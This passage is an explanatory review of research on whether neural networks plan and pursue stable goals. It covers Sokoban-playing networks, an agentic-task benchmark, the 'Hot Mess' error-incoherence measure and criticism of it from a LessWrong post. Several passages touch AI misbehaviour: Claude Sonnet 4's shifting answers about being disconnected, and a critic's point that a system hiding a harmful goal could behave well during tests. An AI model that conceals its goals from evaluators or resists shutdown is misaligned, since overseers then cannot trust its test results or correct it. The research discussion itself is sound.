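Arghal and colleagues also trained classifiers on the model's activations. They recovered several planned moves and a rough map of the grid, including approximately where the model and the goal were. After the model reasoned in writing, its activations contained more information about the next move and less about the layout and later moves. The model's actions broadly fitted its internal map, so some wrong moves may have been reasonable given an inaccurate map. A test of behaviour alone would have counted those moves as weak pursuit of the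 goal.

### Planning in a network with a million parameters

Neither of these studies compared models of different sizes. Studying much smaller networks can show whether pursuing a goal consistently requires scale. The best-studied ones play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish.

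Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network with 1.29 million parameters, less than a ten-thousandth of the size of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model that was best at planning a word ahead. The Sokoban network learned entirely by reinforcement learning. It gained 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target, and lost 0.1 for every move. Nobody gave it a simulator of the game or a method for planning.

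The network learned to plan anyway. A simple classifier could predict from its activations which way it would later push each box, and was right at least 90% of the time for pushes 50 moves away. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers altered the activations to indicate a different direction, and the box went that way in 49% of cases. In a second analysis, they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if the box went in any of them without getting stuck in an obvious way, which raised the figure to 82.5%.

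The network sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although it lost points for every move. Most of these circles began in the first five moves of a level, and the network's plan improved faster during them than during other moves at the same stage. When the researchers made the network wait for six steps before moving, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. They also trained versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, and these often stood still instead of circling. The network had apparently learned to delay acting until its plan was ready.

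Delay helped because the network otherwise acted too soon. In levels it could solve only with six extra thinking steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four moves too early without those steps. Like an animal in the cylinder test, it did better when it did not immediately make the most obvious move.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found similar plans in a network with the same basic design. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's activations to make it plan the long one. Depending on which layer they altered, the network took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases and pushed a box along it in 56% to 81%. Random changes of similar strength worked in 4% to 34% of cases. During training, the network began to benefit from extra thinking time around when its plans became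 readable.

The two groups disagree about how the network plans. Bush and colleagues think it searches forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and changes a route that turns out to be blocked. Taufeeque and colleagues also saw plans change, but found no sign that the network compares several plans and chooses the one with the highest value. They have low confidence in this result. On either account, the network works out a sequence of moves before making them.

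Reinforcement learning can therefore produce both planning and a stable goal in a very small network. But the network's abilities are narrow, much like those of a *Portia* spider choosing a route to its prey. It can only play Sokoban, although its core solved some levels with three to four times the area of its training levels after the researchers replaced the part that chooses the final move. A language model has to handle thousands of kinds of task, which may take a larger network, as Hanna and Ameisen suggest.

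### Training and size in language models

Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, reports evidence that training matters more than size in language models. Roig read 900 records of three models working with files, spreadsheets and databases. Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, did only slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter Granite 4 Small on some tasks that involved uncertainty. DeepSeek V3.1 was the most reliable of the three. It also scored higher than DeepSeek V3, which has the same architecture and number of parameters. Roig attributes V3.1's reliability mainly to reinforcement learning after pretraining.

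This comparison is weaker than it sounds. Roig, the study's only author, works for Kamiwaza AI, which built the benchmark. Llama and Granite nearly tied only on certain tasks; overall, Llama scored above the benchmark's average and Granite scored below it. Llama also uses only 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters at a time, so its total size exaggerates its size advantage. The two DeepSeek models make a better comparison, but DeepSeek also gave V3.1 more training on long documents, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause of the difference between them.

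We can learn from the failures even if the ranking is uninformative. Models often guessed how a database was organised when they could have looked, or replaced a missing item with something similar. The guessing resembles the failure to measure blocks enough times, because in both cases the model had a way to find out and didn't use it.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) made a more direct comparison using the pretrained, instruction-tuned and thinking versions of the Qwen3 models. Accuracy improved much more steeply with size in the thinking models than in the models trained only to follow instructions. Hägele and colleagues suggest that size and reinforcement learning multiply each other's effects.

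Suppose making a model larger adds 5 percentage points to its score without reinforcement learning and 15 points with it. Neither size nor training alone would account for the extra 10 points. The real results can't establish such a combined effect, because the thinking models wrote out their reasoning while the other two versions had to answer immediately. Some of the improvement must come from having time to think. The test also measured accuracy rather than the pursuit of goals.

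### Do more intelligent things behave less coherently?

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggested that intelligence generally makes behaviour less coherent. He observed that humans are the most intelligent animals but often undermine their own plans. He was questioning some arguments about the dangers of advanced AI, which rest on the assumption that a more intelligent system will pursue a single goal more consistently.

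Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea with a survey of 14 people. Four of them listed 60 AI models, living things, well-known humans and organisations. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence, and six ranked it by coherence, meaning how well a single, consistent set of goals could explain what each one does. Nobody did both rankings, and Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the participants his hypothesis. Among living things, organisations and AI models alike, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

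The survey recorded the opinions of a few people who all knew Sohl-Dickstein and had done research in neuroscience or machine learning. They largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood coherence differently. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges that a crow might seem less coherent than a sea anemone only because we understand fewer of the crow's actions.

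The choice of organisations could also have produced the pattern. Suppose an organisation can become well known by being either intelligent or well coordinated. Well-known organisations that lack one quality will then tend to have the other, even if the two are unrelated among organisations in general.

A less coherent system can still be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that a system's effectiveness is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share of that ability it applies coherently. A system with ten times the ability of another but half the coherence would then be five times as effective.

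### Measuring inconsistent errors

Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, later replaced these opinions with measurements. They gave models the same questions at least 30 times and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, so it represents a consistent mistake. Variance measures how much the answers differ from one attempt to the next. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

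error-incoherence = variance / error

For a set of questions, the researchers add up the variance and the error across all the questions before dividing.

For a single software test that a model's program either passes or fails, the error-incoherence equals the pass rate. If the program passes in a fraction p of attempts, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which is p.

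| Pass rate | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

A model that always fails has an error-incoherence of 0, because its error is perfectly consistent. If it fails in only a tenth of attempts, its error-incoherence is 0.9, because those failures depart from what it usually does.

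The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. Their clearest finding was that errors became less consistent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even among attempts at the same question, those that were longer than usual were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

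Hägele and colleagues did not test why this happens. One plausible reason is that each step is another chance for two attempts to diverge. Sinha and colleagues found that mistakes lead to more mistakes, which fits this explanation because a mistake in one attempt can affect everything after it.

A model's answers to questions about its own survival could also be inconsistent. In one of the most variable cases, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked repeatedly about being disconnected and switched between two answers on almost every attempt. Someone who saw only one answer could easily have concluded that the model had a settled desire.

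### Opposite effects of size

To study the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues gave 5,700 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a rough measure of difficulty. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Their remaining errors were also more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, although this last trend was noisy.

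Larger models can have less variance and still have higher error-incoherence if their bias falls faster. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.6 and a variance of 0.2 on hard questions, while a large model has 0.3 and 0.15. The large model makes fewer errors of both kinds, but its error-incoherence is higher:

small model: 0.2 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 25%

large model: 0.15 / (0.3 + 0.15) = 33%

Error-incoherence on the hardest MMLU questions also tended to rise with model size in Google's Gemma 3 models, but not in Meta's Llama 3 models. In both sets of Qwen3 results the researchers analysed, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

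Hägele and colleagues got a clearer result from a simpler experiment. They trained networks with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks got closer to that point, and bias fell much faster than variance as the networks grew. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps.

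Combining several attempts reduces a model's inconsistency without making the model larger. If the attempts are independent, averaging them divides the variance by the number of attempts and leaves the bias unchanged. Averaging up to 32 of o4-mini's answers reduced the variance as expected. This works well for multiple-choice questions, but an AI agent that has deleted a file may not be able to undo the deletion and try again.

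Hägele and colleagues concluded that scale alone is unlikely to eliminate error-incoherence. They expect failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They also think developers should worry relatively more about training a model towards a badly chosen goal, because that would produce a consistent error.

### Does error-incoherence measure the pursuit of a goal?

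The measurements are useful, but the conclusion about goals drew strong criticism. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that error-incoherence has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A system that almost always achieved a harmful goal could score very high on error-incoherence if its few errors were random. A broken model that gave the same answer to every question would score 0.

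The software test shows the same problem. When a model's pass rate improves from 50% to 90%, its results vary less from one attempt to the next, and most people would call it more consistent. But its error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

Bias is also a poor measure of whether a model has the wrong goal. The smallest networks in the imitation experiment had a large bias because they couldn't reach the lowest point, not because they had a different target. Variance doesn't show that a goal is missing, either. One reader of the post pointed out that the best strategy in some games is to choose at random. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, a good player varies its moves in order to win.

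The post also objects to the emphasis on larger models being less coherent. In the Gemma 3 results, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five question groups and rose only slightly in the hardest group. The overall evidence on size is mixed, and one can't reasonably extrapolate from a noisy trend among models of up to 32 billion parameters to far more capable systems.

Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Only a tiny fraction of the ways a complex system could behave involve consistently pursuing one fixed objective. The post's reply, written by Claude Opus 4.5, is that only a tiny fraction of possible systems write grammatical English, yet language models write it very well. Developers train models to complete long and difficult tasks rather than picking systems at random, and this training rewards consistent effort towards a goal.

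The main finding, that longer tasks produce less consistent errors, is a real result about reliability. Another reader made the weaker objection that this was obvious, because any system makes more random mistakes when a task is harder. But harder work does not automatically raise error-incoherence, since a lower pass rate on a single software test reduces it.

A member of the research team replied that the group agreed with some of the criticisms. The researcher accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligent AI, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", and in the current online summary Hägele and colleagues describe its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent. They still expect advanced systems to fail mostly in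 ways that don't correspond to any stable goal.

A reader who partly defended the paper gave a better reason for connecting the measure with goals. A capable system that has learned the wrong goal should usually fail the same way each time. One game-playing agent, for example, learned to run to the right instead of fetching a coin. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence that a system has not learned the wrong goal.

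The post's author replied that a system hiding a harmful goal would behave well during tests, so its measured errors could still look random. The defence works better for a system that openly pursues the wrong goal, like the coin-game agent, than for one that can tell when it is being tested. Even a model that isn't hiding its goal could pursue a stable goal unreliably, and repeated answers to questions with known solutions would not distinguish it from a model with no stable goal.
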